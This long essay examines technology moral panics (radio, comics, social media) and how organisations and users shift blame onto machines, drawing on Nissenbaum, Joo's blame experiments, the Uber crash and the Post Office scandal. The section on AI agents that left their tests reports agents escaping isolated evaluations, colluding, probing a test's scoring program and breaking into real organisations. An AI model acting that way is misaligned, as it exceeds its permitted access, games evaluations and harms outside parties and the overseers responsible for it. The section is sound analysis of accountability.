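*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) quotes Cohen's description of how a moral panic typically unfolds. A group, a person or a condition comes to look like a threat to society's values. Journalists present it in a simplified, stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Then the trouble fades, or it gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics survive only in folklore, but others lead to changes in the law.

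In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's idea of moral panic into five criteria. The first two are concern about some reported behaviour and hostility towards the people responsible, whom Cohen called "folk devils". The third is a consensus that the threat is serious. The fourth is disproportion, because people exaggerate how common or dangerous the behaviour is. The fifth is volatility, since the reaction flares up suddenly and can die down just as fast. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) treats their model as an American version of a British theory, and lists media violence among the main subjects researchers have studied with it.

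Garland thinks the list leaves out an essential feature of moral panics, which is that people treat the behaviour as a symptom. They say "It's not just this" and go on to everything else that is wrong with the country. Complaints about technology often widen in the same way, from a teenager's phone to absent parents, failing schools and the decline of reading.

Machines fit the hostility criterion for a moral panic badly. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and a machine such as a radio can't be a wrongdoer. Sometimes the manufacturers or the young people who use the device fill that role. When nobody does, the alarm is only partly a moral panic in Cohen's sense.

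### Orben's cycle, from radio to the next device

In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, published a study of hundreds of children aged six to sixteen who followed crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted, and that many took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed the most were more nervous, and ate and slept worse. Americans had owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and owned 44 million by 1940, a huge change in how children spent their time, though many parents today would be pleased to find a child listening to a radio play.

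The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, compares researchers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever. Each new device sets off the same four-stage cycle.

Orben traces the first stage, alarm, partly to technological determinism, and cites a survey from the 1990s in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who believe this and also think a device affects every child in the same way will naturally be frightened when the device reaches their home. In 1935, the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out".

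In the second stage, politicians take up the alarm and ask scientists for answers. Comic books are the clearest example. In 1954, when Americans were worried about juvenile delinquency, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wrote that comics contributed to many children's "maladjustments". The eminent sociologist C. Wright Mills praised his book in the New York Times, and legislators restricted comics. Orben argues that delinquency had other possible causes that were much harder to tackle, and that a politician who attacks comics looks like a champion of children while giving up very little. She cites Senator Estes Kefauver as someone who gained from this, but the example is weaker than she suggests. He ran for president after investigating comics, but he had already run in 1952.

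The third stage is hurried research. Scientists first ask whether radio, television or the smartphone harms children, without distinguishing between uses of the device or between children. Later they notice that the answer depends on the child's age, on what the child is listening to or watching, and on whether unhappy children seek out the device. Film researchers had reached this point by 1933, when the Payne Fund studies tested whether a film's effects depended on a viewer's age, sex and past experience. But researchers have no shared theory for applying such findings to the next device, so those who study it start again with the same crude question.

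In the fourth stage, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to it. Evidence about the older one comes too slowly to guide policy, and by then the device is part of ordinary life and hard to change. After legislators restricted comics, young people were still aggressive, and other critics blamed television and then video games.

Orben's history makes a persuasive case that alarms about new technologies recur, but she chose the cases and didn't count how often the alarms were right. Her fourth stage also weakens the moral people usually draw from stories like Preston's. If the public stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, and not because anyone had settled the question, the end of the worry isn't evidence that radio was harmless. Radio probably was mostly harmless, but that conclusion needs other evidence.

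### Why a machine makes an attractive culprit

People who believe that things have got worse look for something new to blame, because something that has always been there can't easily explain a recent change. But people nearly always believe that things have got worse. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* traces complaints about the decline of the young back to at least the fifth century BCE, and notes that Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful. Hardly anyone now says that writing corrupts children. The paper finds that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, possibly because experience corrects a prejudice, or because people are reluctant to think that they were corrupted themselves.

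A device is also easy to see and count. A child staring at a screen is easier to photograph than a slowly growing housing shortage or a cut to a counselling service. Devices also spread while much else is changing. Between 1922 and 1940, the number of radios in America rose more than 7,000-fold. Anything else that rose over those years, from the federal budget to the number of refrigerators, will correlate with radio ownership whether or not they are related.

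Orben also quotes the view that technology panics let politicians avoid harder questions about racial justice, economic opportunity and the quality of schools. She mentions Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, who won good press by promoting screen-time limits for teenagers and talking about standing up to social media companies, but achieved little. He was also responsible for mental health services in England, so he had some reason to prefer talking about screens, though that doesn't prove it was his motive.

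Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, thought the word "technology" makes it easier to blame technology for social problems. Marx (2010) writes in *Technology* that the word entered English in the seventeenth century as the name of a field of study, like "biology". The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still used it that way in 1861. The modern sense, covering machines and technical methods in general, caught on among American scholars only around 1900 and among the public in the 1930s.

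Marx argues that people needed a new word because the things they were describing had changed. A loom is a single machine, but a railway includes locomotives, track, stations, a corporation with a great deal of capital, telegraphers, brakemen, and regulations that standardised time across the country. "Technology" came to cover all of it. Yet people who hear the word picture the locomotive and forget the owners and managers who decide where the line goes and what to charge. Marx calls this reification, the philosopher Georg Lukács's term for treating relations between people as if they were a thing.

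Marx's example is a common statement in American history, that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and sent black farm workers north in the Great Migration. Because the machine is its subject, the statement leaves out the landowners who bought the machine and the racial order they maintained. It also gets the order of events wrong, which Marx doesn't mention. The migration was under way by the First World War, about three decades before planters had a picking machine that worked well enough to buy in quantity. Asking first who left, when, and what drove them out makes that mistake less likely.

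Marx concludes that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." This is right about technology in general, which includes nearly everything people use to do anything, but less obviously right about a particular machine. When mechanical pickers did arrive, planters could dismiss workers they had previously needed. The dismissals required both the machine and the owner's decision, so a history that mentions only one is incomplete.

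### Video games and school shootings

If people blame a technology because of the evidence against it, how much they blame it should not depend on who used it. *He does not look like video games made him do it* (Markey, Ivory and colleagues, 2020) tested this with school shootings in the United States.

MIT Technology Review's *The connection between video games and mass shootings isn’t just wrong* (2019) describes an experiment in which 169 students read an invented news story about an 18-year-old gunman who was obsessed with violent video games. Half of them saw a mug shot of a white man with the story, and half saw a mug shot of a black man. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the games had probably played a part. They blamed the games more when the gunman was white, though the difference was small but statistically significant. 88% of the students were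 white.

The second study covered 204,796 news articles about 204 mass shootings. Articles about school shootings were 8.35 times as likely to discuss video games if the gunman was white.

The experiment is better evidence than the newspaper ratio, though the ratio is more striking. Real white and black gunmen may have differed in how much they played or in what the police found in their bedrooms, and journalists may simply have reported those differences. In the experiment only the photograph changed, so at least some of the students' blame must have come from something other than the games. Ivory's explanation, in Scienceline (2019), is that people who stereotype black men as violent don't feel that a black gunman's crime needs explaining, but are surprised by a white gunman and look for a cause outside him.

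The study shows people blaming games for reasons unrelated to the games, but scapegoating also requires that they blame someone else less as a result, which the study didn't measure. Ivory believes they do. He told MIT Technology Review that politicians bring up video games when they would rather not discuss firearms policy. That is plausible, since time spent debating games could have been spent debating guns, but it is his opinion and not a finding of either study.

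### How anyone knows that an alarm is disproportionate

To justify calling an alarm a moral panic, people need to know roughly how large the actual harm is. Often they don't, and then they argue in a circle, calling the alarm a panic because the danger is small and citing the apparent panic as evidence that the danger is small.

Goode has defended the concept against critics who say that nobody can measure disproportion. He thinks they contradict themselves, because they also call the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s a reasonable response to a real danger, which is itself a judgement of proportion. He has a point, though the critics could be making one argument as a fallback for the other. His evidence about LSD is more useful. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug "the greatest threat facing the country today", ahead of the Vietnam War. In 1967 the journal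 Science published a poor study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes. The claim was reported widely, but the careful refutation in 1971 did not get the same coverage.

Goode uses cases like these to draw up a list of warning signs: horror stories that turn out to be false, descriptions of the worst outcome as the typical one, words like "plague" and "scourge", and politicians' proposals to suspend constitutional rights. He also compares reactions to different drugs. Alcohol harms unborn children and makes some people think they are invincible, yet it caused far less outrage than LSD.

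Some of these clues are better evidence of exaggerated fear than others. False stories are good evidence because someone has checked them against the facts. Strong language is much weaker evidence because people also use words like "epidemic" when the danger is real. The comparison with alcohol shows that the public treated the two drugs inconsistently, which could mean that it feared LSD too much or alcohol too little.

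Slačálek's conclusion in *Morální panika a její kritici* that due proportion "cannot be judged scientifically" is fair for dangers that haven't happened yet, but goes too far for dangers with a record. Investigators could look for the satanic cults that were supposed to be abusing British children in the early 1990s, and the panic, as Garland says, seems to have been entirely delusional. The alarm about AI in September 2026 was far too mild if Hubinger's estimate of a greater than one-in-ten chance of extinction is right, but probably excessive if the true figure is one in a million. Readers can't tell from the tone of the coverage which figure is closer to the truth.

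Leaded petrol shows how badly the signs of a panic can mislead. In October 1924 workers at a New Jersey refinery who were making tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive, began to hallucinate. Five died and dozens fell ill. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, and sales resumed. Because the alarm was sudden, lurid and short, an observer with Goode's list might well have dismissed it as a panic. But lead from exhaust pipes damaged children's brains for half a century before governments began to phase out the fuel in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

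Something similar could be true of alarms that people remember as comic. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that portable cameras and, later, drones set off "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and suggests that some present worries about AI may fade in the same way. Perhaps they will, but the people who objected to the first portable cameras feared that strangers would photograph them without permission, and strangers now do so constantly. Society adapted, but people still lost some of their privacy.

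### Social media and teenagers' mental health

The biggest current dispute of this kind is about whether smartphones and social media have made teenagers mentally ill. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that they have. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, began to climb in the early 2010s, just as teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. He proposes that phones could do the damage by reducing time with friends in person, cutting into sleep, breaking up attention and encouraging compulsive use. He also argues that the harm is collective. A girl who quits Instagram on her own loses touch with her friends, so he wants rules that apply to everyone, including no social media before 16.

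Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, argued in a Nature review that the evidence doesn't support Jonathan Haidt's claim that social media is causing an epidemic of teenage mental illness. She and hundreds of other researchers had looked for large effects and found small effects, mixed results or no effect. Where studies do link social media use and distress over time, she wrote, the reason may be that young people who are already struggling use social media more. She worries that blaming phones will distract from other causes of distress, such as violence, discrimination, poverty and a lack of treatment.

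In earlier work, Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that differences in digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, a much-quoted figure in this dispute that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Future, a magazine published by Andreessen's investment firm, repeated the now-famous comparison that eating potatoes had nearly the same association with well-being and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

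The comparison with potatoes doesn't refute Haidt. The figure averages boys with girls, and social media with television, games and messaging. It also measures only differences between teenagers at one time. In a town where everyone drinks the same contaminated water, how much each person drinks might explain very little about who falls ill, even if the water is the reason the whole town is sicker than it used to be. Similarly, if social media harms a whole generation by changing how everyone socialises, a survey of that generation could miss most of the harm.

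Experiments address the question of which came first. In 2025 Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a very large one, run with Meta before the 2020 US election. They paid some Facebook and Instagram users to leave the platform for six weeks and compared them with others who left for only one. The six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

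Those numbers are small but not trivial. Suppose 10% of a population is depressed, and that depression means scoring beyond some point on a bell curve. A shift of 0.06 standard deviations toward depression would raise the share to about 11%, which is 10,000 extra people in every million. A rise to 15% would take a shift of about 0.25, four times as much. So an effect of this size could be well worth preventing and still leave most of a large increase unexplained. The participants were adults who left while their friends stayed, and Haidt can fairly say that this isn't the situation he is worried about.

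Studies that follow children over time disagree about whether social media use predicts worse mental health. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child used social media more than was usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use, which fits Haidt's argument. A University of Manchester team that followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 reported in early 2026 that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression the next year. Both teams relied on children's own reports of their time online, which are not very accurate.

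On this evidence, social media probably does some harm to some teenagers, but it hasn't been proven to be the main cause of the rise in mental illness. A stronger test would remove it from whole groups of friends at once. Australia may have begun one in December 2025, when its ban on accounts for under-16s came into force. If Haidt is right, Australian teenagers should improve relative to those in a similar country without a ban, such as New Zealand, and those who stopped using social media should improve most. The ban will test very little if most teenagers evade it, but if most leave the platforms and don't improve, his case will be much weaker.

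If social media has even a modest effect, it is not simply a scapegoat. It would become one if people gave it all the blame and then asked less of everyone else, for example if a government banned the apps and let the waiting list for treatment grow. The claim also needs to be more specific than "phones". Companies chose endless feeds and night-time notifications and could change them. Critics who name these features are blaming an organisation for a decision, so Marx's objection no longer applies.

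### The scapegoat defence

The idea that critics are panicking is useful to technology companies and their allies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation is a Washington think tank whose funders have included Google and other technology companies. Its notice for an opinion article compares technology to the goat in the biblical ritual, an innocent party that people load with their own sins. The analogy assumes the innocence that the article was supposed to prove, since a goat can't cause a community's sins, but a recommendation system might well help to spread a lie.

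ITIF also interviewed Orben for a podcast, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020). The episode description refers to generations of "fear mongers" who blamed books, bicycles and email for society's ills. Her article is far less comforting to the industry. She writes that nobody can assume companies design technologies for the public good, and that really harmful ones will eventually appear. She wants experts to recommend policies early, before the science is complete, and correct them as evidence comes in.

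ITIF's funding is a reason to check its arguments but not to reject them, and some of them are good. ITIF's *Maybe Everything Isn't Tech's Fault* discusses a family's lawsuit against Google after a man following Google Maps drove off a collapsed bridge and drowned. ITIF blames the owner of the private road or the driver, and says that nobody sues the makers of paper maps. But Google, unlike those makers, can correct a map that people are already using. The family alleged that people had told the company about the bridge years earlier. If that is true, Google shares the blame, and ITIF's account leaves out Google's share.

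ITIF does better with the second case, in which police arrested a black man for a fraud committed in Louisiana when he wasn't in the state. A detective had obtained the warrant based only on a facial recognition match, which the makers of such software tell police never to do. ITIF is right that blaming the software lets the detective off lightly. It adds that police in Denver wrongly arrested at least 500 people over seven years, many because they shared a name with a suspect, and that facial recognition plays a part in only a tiny fraction of wrongful arrests. That may only mean that police don't use the software very often. Comparing it with ordinary carelessness would require the number of wrongful arrests per thousand searches and per thousand warrants obtained in the usual way.

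## How organisations and users shift blame onto machines

The Louisiana arrest involved one detective, one warrant and one piece of software. In a case that small, an investigator can list everyone who took part and ask who avoids responsibility when the software is blamed. That is much harder to do for a complaint about what phones have done to a generation. Blaming the software often protects the organisation that built or bought it, and sometimes the person using it. But blame also shifts from a machine to an employee who had little control over it.

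### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. She took her idea of blame from Joel Feinberg, who thought people were to blame for a harm if their faulty actions had caused it. Accountable people step forward to answer for such harms. Nissenbaum feared that in a computerised society nobody would, either because they honestly didn't know whose fault it was or because they were avoiding the question. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to systems that learn from data.

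One of the four barriers she described is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell who caused a failure. The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its programmer, manufacturer and operators could each blame the others. The programmer had written faulty code. The manufacturer had left out the hardware locks that protected patients on an earlier model, and had told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. The operators had grown used to cryptic error messages that usually meant nothing.

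The belief that all software contains bugs can make a particular error look unavoidable rather than the result of bad work, which hides fault even when the cause is known. Blaming the computer treats a machine as a moral agent and hides the people who could answer for the harm. Nissenbaum also criticised "ownership without liability", in which software companies claim all the rights of ownership but deny responsibility for what their products do, using terms that customers accept without reading.

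Machine learning raises all of these barriers. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool from a firm that adapted another company's model, which a third company trained on records from a data broker. Cooper and colleagues point out that when brokers hold so much of the data, it is hard to trace where any of it came from.

A bug in a machine-learning system may also not come from a faulty line of code. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of a black software developer and his friend as gorillas. No programmer had written an instruction to do this, so Google had no line to correct and instead stopped the software from labelling anything a gorilla. Developers can truthfully say that every statistical system makes some mistakes, but people chose the training photos, decided how much to test the labels on dark-skinned faces, and judged the software good enough to release. Cooper and colleagues think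 research on robustness, which tests whether a model behaves as expected in unusual or hostile conditions, can help somewhat. Developers who have to state their expectations in advance can't so easily blame a failure on bad luck.

Their other remedy comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist. The actor has to explain itself to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose a penalty. Setting up such a relationship means deciding who answers, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. Whoever answers need not have made the mistake. A law might make the company's officers answerable because they can explain the system, or the company itself because it has the money to compensate people.

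That is a practical answer to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to harm and no person seems fully answerable for it. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, was worried about machines that learn, because their makers can't fully predict or control what they will do. He may be right that nobody deserves moral blame in some of these cases, but that doesn't mean nobody should pay for the harm. People who keep tigers, for example, have to pay for the damage the animals do even if they caged them carefully.

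### "Very complex algorithms"

In December 2020, only seven of the more than 1,300 resident physicians (doctors still in training) at Stanford Medical Center were on the list for the first COVID-19 vaccines, though many of them were treating COVID-19 patients. The list included some administrators and people who were working from home. At least 100 residents protested. Stanford's leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". The psychologist Minjoo Joo recounts the episode at the start of *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a 2024 article in PLOS ONE.

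The algorithm was a simple formula that added up points for age, job and a few other factors, with no machine learning, according to a description journalists obtained. Residents scored badly partly because they were young and partly because they moved between departments and had no fixed location to enter. Anyone could have calculated a resident's score by hand. People at Stanford chose the factors and their weights, and someone could have asked why the list included only seven residents.

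It is less clear whether the formula became a scapegoat. The leaders' explanation blamed it more than it deserved, but the residents didn't blame the leaders any less. They protested to the hospital's management, which apologised and promised to change the plan. This was at most a failed attempt at scapegoating, and it may only have been a clumsy explanation.

Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to refund him. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt could have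 found the correct rule on another page of the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

Users also blame the tools they rely on. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He said he hadn't known it could make up cases. That was a fairly good excuse for the filing, since ChatGPT was only a few months old, but a worse one for standing by the cases, as he and a colleague did, after their opponents said they couldn't find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

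The broadest version of this excuse blames technology in general. Mowshowitz (2008), in *Technology as excuse for questionable ethics*, argues that people who describe technology as an independent agent relieve themselves of responsibility, because nobody can expect people in the grip of irresistible forces to behave well or look for a solution. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) was struck by a scene of this kind in a recent documentary about AI. Dario Amodei tells the director, Daniel Roher, that all this was fated, that the train will not stop, and that anyone who stands in front of it will only get run over. But in September Amodei proposed slowing the industry down, which assumes that people control its pace and that he is one of them, even if a single company may well be unable to stop it.

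### Experiments on who gets the blame

Joo studied whether people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, and whether they then blame the humans involved less. The data come from January and February 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when few participants could have had a long conversation with a machine.

In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents, including the vaccine list and the photo labels. They rated the AI from 1 to 7 on abilities such as planning its actions, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions. Then they divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on this scale of mind was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. The shares given to the programmer and the government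 did not change significantly. This was a correlation, so people who already blamed the AI may have rated it as more intentional for that reason.

The second study was an experiment with 163 people. Some read about an AI that was described as if it were a person. In the vaccine story, it was called Tay, a tall man of 30 who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars* and had a dog. Tay was also the name of a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted racist messages. The others read the same story without the description. This time, participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The description raised blame on the AI by about two-thirds of a point. Blame on the other parties didn't change significantly and, if anything, went up.

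In the third study, 101 participants read a story about an AI that showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. The story described what the company, the programmer and the management team had each done, because the earlier stories had described only the AI's part. In the humanlike version, the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. Participants went back to dividing 100% of the blame.

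| Study | How participants assigned blame | Blame on a more humanlike AI | Blame on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (180 people) | Divided 100% | Higher | Lower |
| 2 (163 people) | Rated each party separately | Higher | No significant change |
| 3 (101 people) | Divided 100% | Higher | Lower |

The company benefited only when participants had a fixed total of blame to divide, and arithmetic may explain most of that benefit. A participant might give the company 50%, the programmer 30%, and the AI and the government 10% each. If Tony's guitar leads them to give the AI 20%, the extra ten points must come from the other three. They may take them from the company because it has the largest share, without thinking any better of how it behaved. With separate scales, participants could blame the AI more without blaming the company less, which is roughly what happened in the second study. Joo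 suggests instead that companies escape blame because their structures are complex and opaque, while a programmer's role is clear. Joo also urges caution, because the result depends so much on how participants recorded their blame.

The third study's results are also weaker than they look. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. The p-values were 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. An ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double both, putting them above the usual limit of 0.05. Joo had predicted the AI result from the start, so a one-tailed test is defensible there. It is harder to defend for the company, because Joo had deliberately not predicted which human party would escape blame, although the first study had by then pointed to the company.

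Participants also read that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. Someone who accepts this as part of the story has good reason to hold him more responsible, so the extra blame need not be a mistake. The hobbies in the second study are better evidence of a mistake, since liking *Star Wars* has no bearing on anyone's guilt. Even with these descriptions, participants consistently blamed the AI less than the company.

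Making an AI seem human appears to attract some blame to it, but there is little evidence that this protects the company. Other research that Joo cites is mixed. In some studies of crashes, people who saw a vehicle as more autonomous blamed manufacturers and governments more. That makes sense if they reason that when a car has no driver, only its maker can be held responsible.

Self-interest has a more obvious effect on blame. In a 2024 article that Joo draws on, Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian studied decisions that a person and an AI make together. People tended to take responsibility themselves when things went well and to assign it to the AI when things went badly. They did this for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's, which suggests that they weren't just misunderstanding what machines can do, since they would then have excused strangers as readily as themselves. The results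 also varied depending on whether people divided a fixed total of blame between the person and the AI or rated each on a separate scale, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on any one measure of blame.

A company can also benefit when people don't think the machine has a mind. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about employers that had discriminated against women in hiring. People felt less outrage when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a human had, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. Some of the blame disappears here, rather than moving to the machine as it does with Tony.

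Part of this reaction is reasonable, because a manager who despises women is guilty of something that a badly designed formula is not. But a woman who is denied a job because of the formula is no better off than one rejected by the manager, and an employer can run the formula on thousands of applicants before anyone notices. The employer's liability ought to depend on what it checked before using the system, and a court can learn very little about those checks from the fact that no bigot was involved.

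### When a person takes the blame for a machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish noticed that when automation fails, the nearest human operator often gets the blame, despite having had limited control over what the system did. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

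In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing how it classified her, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if something went wrong, but investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her.

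Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly and supervising its drivers weakly. People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Nobody else faced criminal punishment, although Vasquez had no say in most of the causes of the death.

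In Britain's Post Office scandal, people were convicted on the evidence of faulty software. From 1999 the Post Office ran its branches' accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office accused the people who ran the branch of taking the money. Courts convicted more than 900 branch operators over the next 16 years, and some went to prison. Many of them said from the beginning that the software was wrong, but English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them a reason to doubt it, and the accused had no access to the records that would have shown the errors. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

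Like Stanford's leaders, those postmasters blamed a computer, but they were right. A court that treated every complaint about software as an excuse would repeat the mistake. A more useful question is who could have examined the system. Stanford could have checked its formula in an afternoon. The postmasters couldn't check Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu could, so the branches' claim that the software was at fault deserved more trust than head office's claim that it was working.

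### AI agents that left their tests

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of blame in a new form, because the software had done something nobody at OpenAI had asked it to do. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking skills, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

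OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). yomoyomo lists other cases from press reports. Google's Gemini hacked another company during a test, and Google kept quiet about it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health insurance site, and the notification came 84 days later. The column also mentions reports that OpenAI executives ignored repeated staff warnings about weak security.

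Who gets blamed for what such agents do depends partly on how people describe it. How dangerous the agents are is a separate question that requires testing what they can do. In October, the journalist Chris Hedges introduced an interview about AI, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, by saying that more than 1,000 AI systems "broke out of their containers, colluding in secret". He said that the swarm "developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it", and that OpenAI was fortunate that someone discovered the "rogue activity". METR's account casts doubt on the claim about goals. An agent that tries to find out how a test will score it is still pursuing something close to what its training rewarded, even if its makers never intended the method.

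When Nick Leeson's secret losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, he became famous as a "rogue trader". He had deceived his employer, but Barings had let him run both the trading and the office that checked the trades, which a careful bank would not have allowed. The phrase described Leeson accurately but left out the bank's failure. "Rogue AI" works in the same way. It suggests that one member broke away from a sound system, which discourages people from asking whether the system was sound.

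The companies' more technical vocabulary can have a similar effect. Somebody configured the evaluation, and somebody else may have decided that nobody needed to check it, but calling it "misconfigured" makes the error sound like one of Nissenbaum's bugs, something that just happens to software. The problem of many hands also applies, because separate teams may have trained the agents, designed the test and built the barriers around it, and each could reasonably have expected another to prevent an escape.

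Still, vivid language about machines doesn't always shield the people who made them from blame. The text introducing Hedges' interview calls AI's "military-contracting capitalists" a greater risk than the technology itself, and names Altman and Musk. A listener who blamed only the swarm would have missed the programme's point. This is consistent with Joo's second study, which used separate scales and found that participants who blamed the AI more didn't excuse the company.

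### Gebru's bridge

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, thinks it is a mistake to talk about AI models as if they made decisions, as companies do when they announce with alarm that a model has gone rogue. She compares this to saying that a bridge decided to collapse. As yomoyomo reports her argument, people who investigate a fallen bridge ask who built such a flimsy one, not whether it was ethical or conscious, or why it chose to fall. Bridges need permits and inspections, and anyone discussing the bridge's decision has lost track of what matters.

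Gebru made a related complaint on Democracy Now! on 1 October, two days after AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. She said that the companies advertise their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable they are, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). This is an example of what Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability, pursued here through voluntary standards rather than terms of service.

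Even when it is clear who should answer for a failure, investigators still have to establish what failed. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, near Seattle, bounced so much in the wind that people nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. In November 1940, four months after it opened, it twisted itself apart. Despite the nickname, nobody thought the bridge had intended to collapse, and the designer's reputation still suffered. Engineers spent years working out how the wind had made the deck twist, and designers began to test models of new bridges in wind tunnels.

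An AI agent also differs from a bridge because it can try another route when the first one fails. Agents did this in tests, so a company that wants to contain them has to plan for it. An investigator who refused to describe what the agents were trying to do, for fear of making them sound human, would have trouble explaining why the barriers failed. "Unreliable" is an incomplete description of a system that could break into another company's servers, since it was good at getting in but didn't reliably stay where it belonged.

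Saying that an AI system acted by itself is compatible with holding its maker liable. In the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that AI models are "doing felonies by themselves". Taken literally this is wrong, since a felony generally requires a guilty mind and no prosecutor can charge a model. But in the same column he calls AI just a product, which governments can regulate and whose release they can pause. He is right to see no conflict between the two statements. In many places, the owner of a dog that has bitten someone is liable for the next bite because the owner knew the dog was dangerous. A victim's lawyer will therefore describe the dog as vicious, while the owner will usually deny that it has behaved this way before.

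An AI company could also argue, like the owner, that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. That might have been a fair defence of the first break-in, but it became much weaker after July, when any company testing agents could read about several such break-ins. It would be weaker still for OpenAI if, as the press reported, its own staff had warned executives about security. In the Australian case, the argument doesn't apply to what happened after the break-in. An agent may have found its own way into the health insurance site, but it did not contribute to the 84-day delay before the notification.

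## Job losses blamed on AI

When a company lays off staff and says that AI made them unnecessary, it blames a machine for a decision its managers made. This may be fair, since AI is a scapegoat only if it is blamed for more than it caused and someone else is blamed less as a result. For job losses, unlike most of the harms in this debate, economists can roughly estimate both how much AI is blamed and how much it caused, because employers publicly give their reasons for cutting jobs and payroll records show which jobs are disappearing.

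### What the layoff counts record

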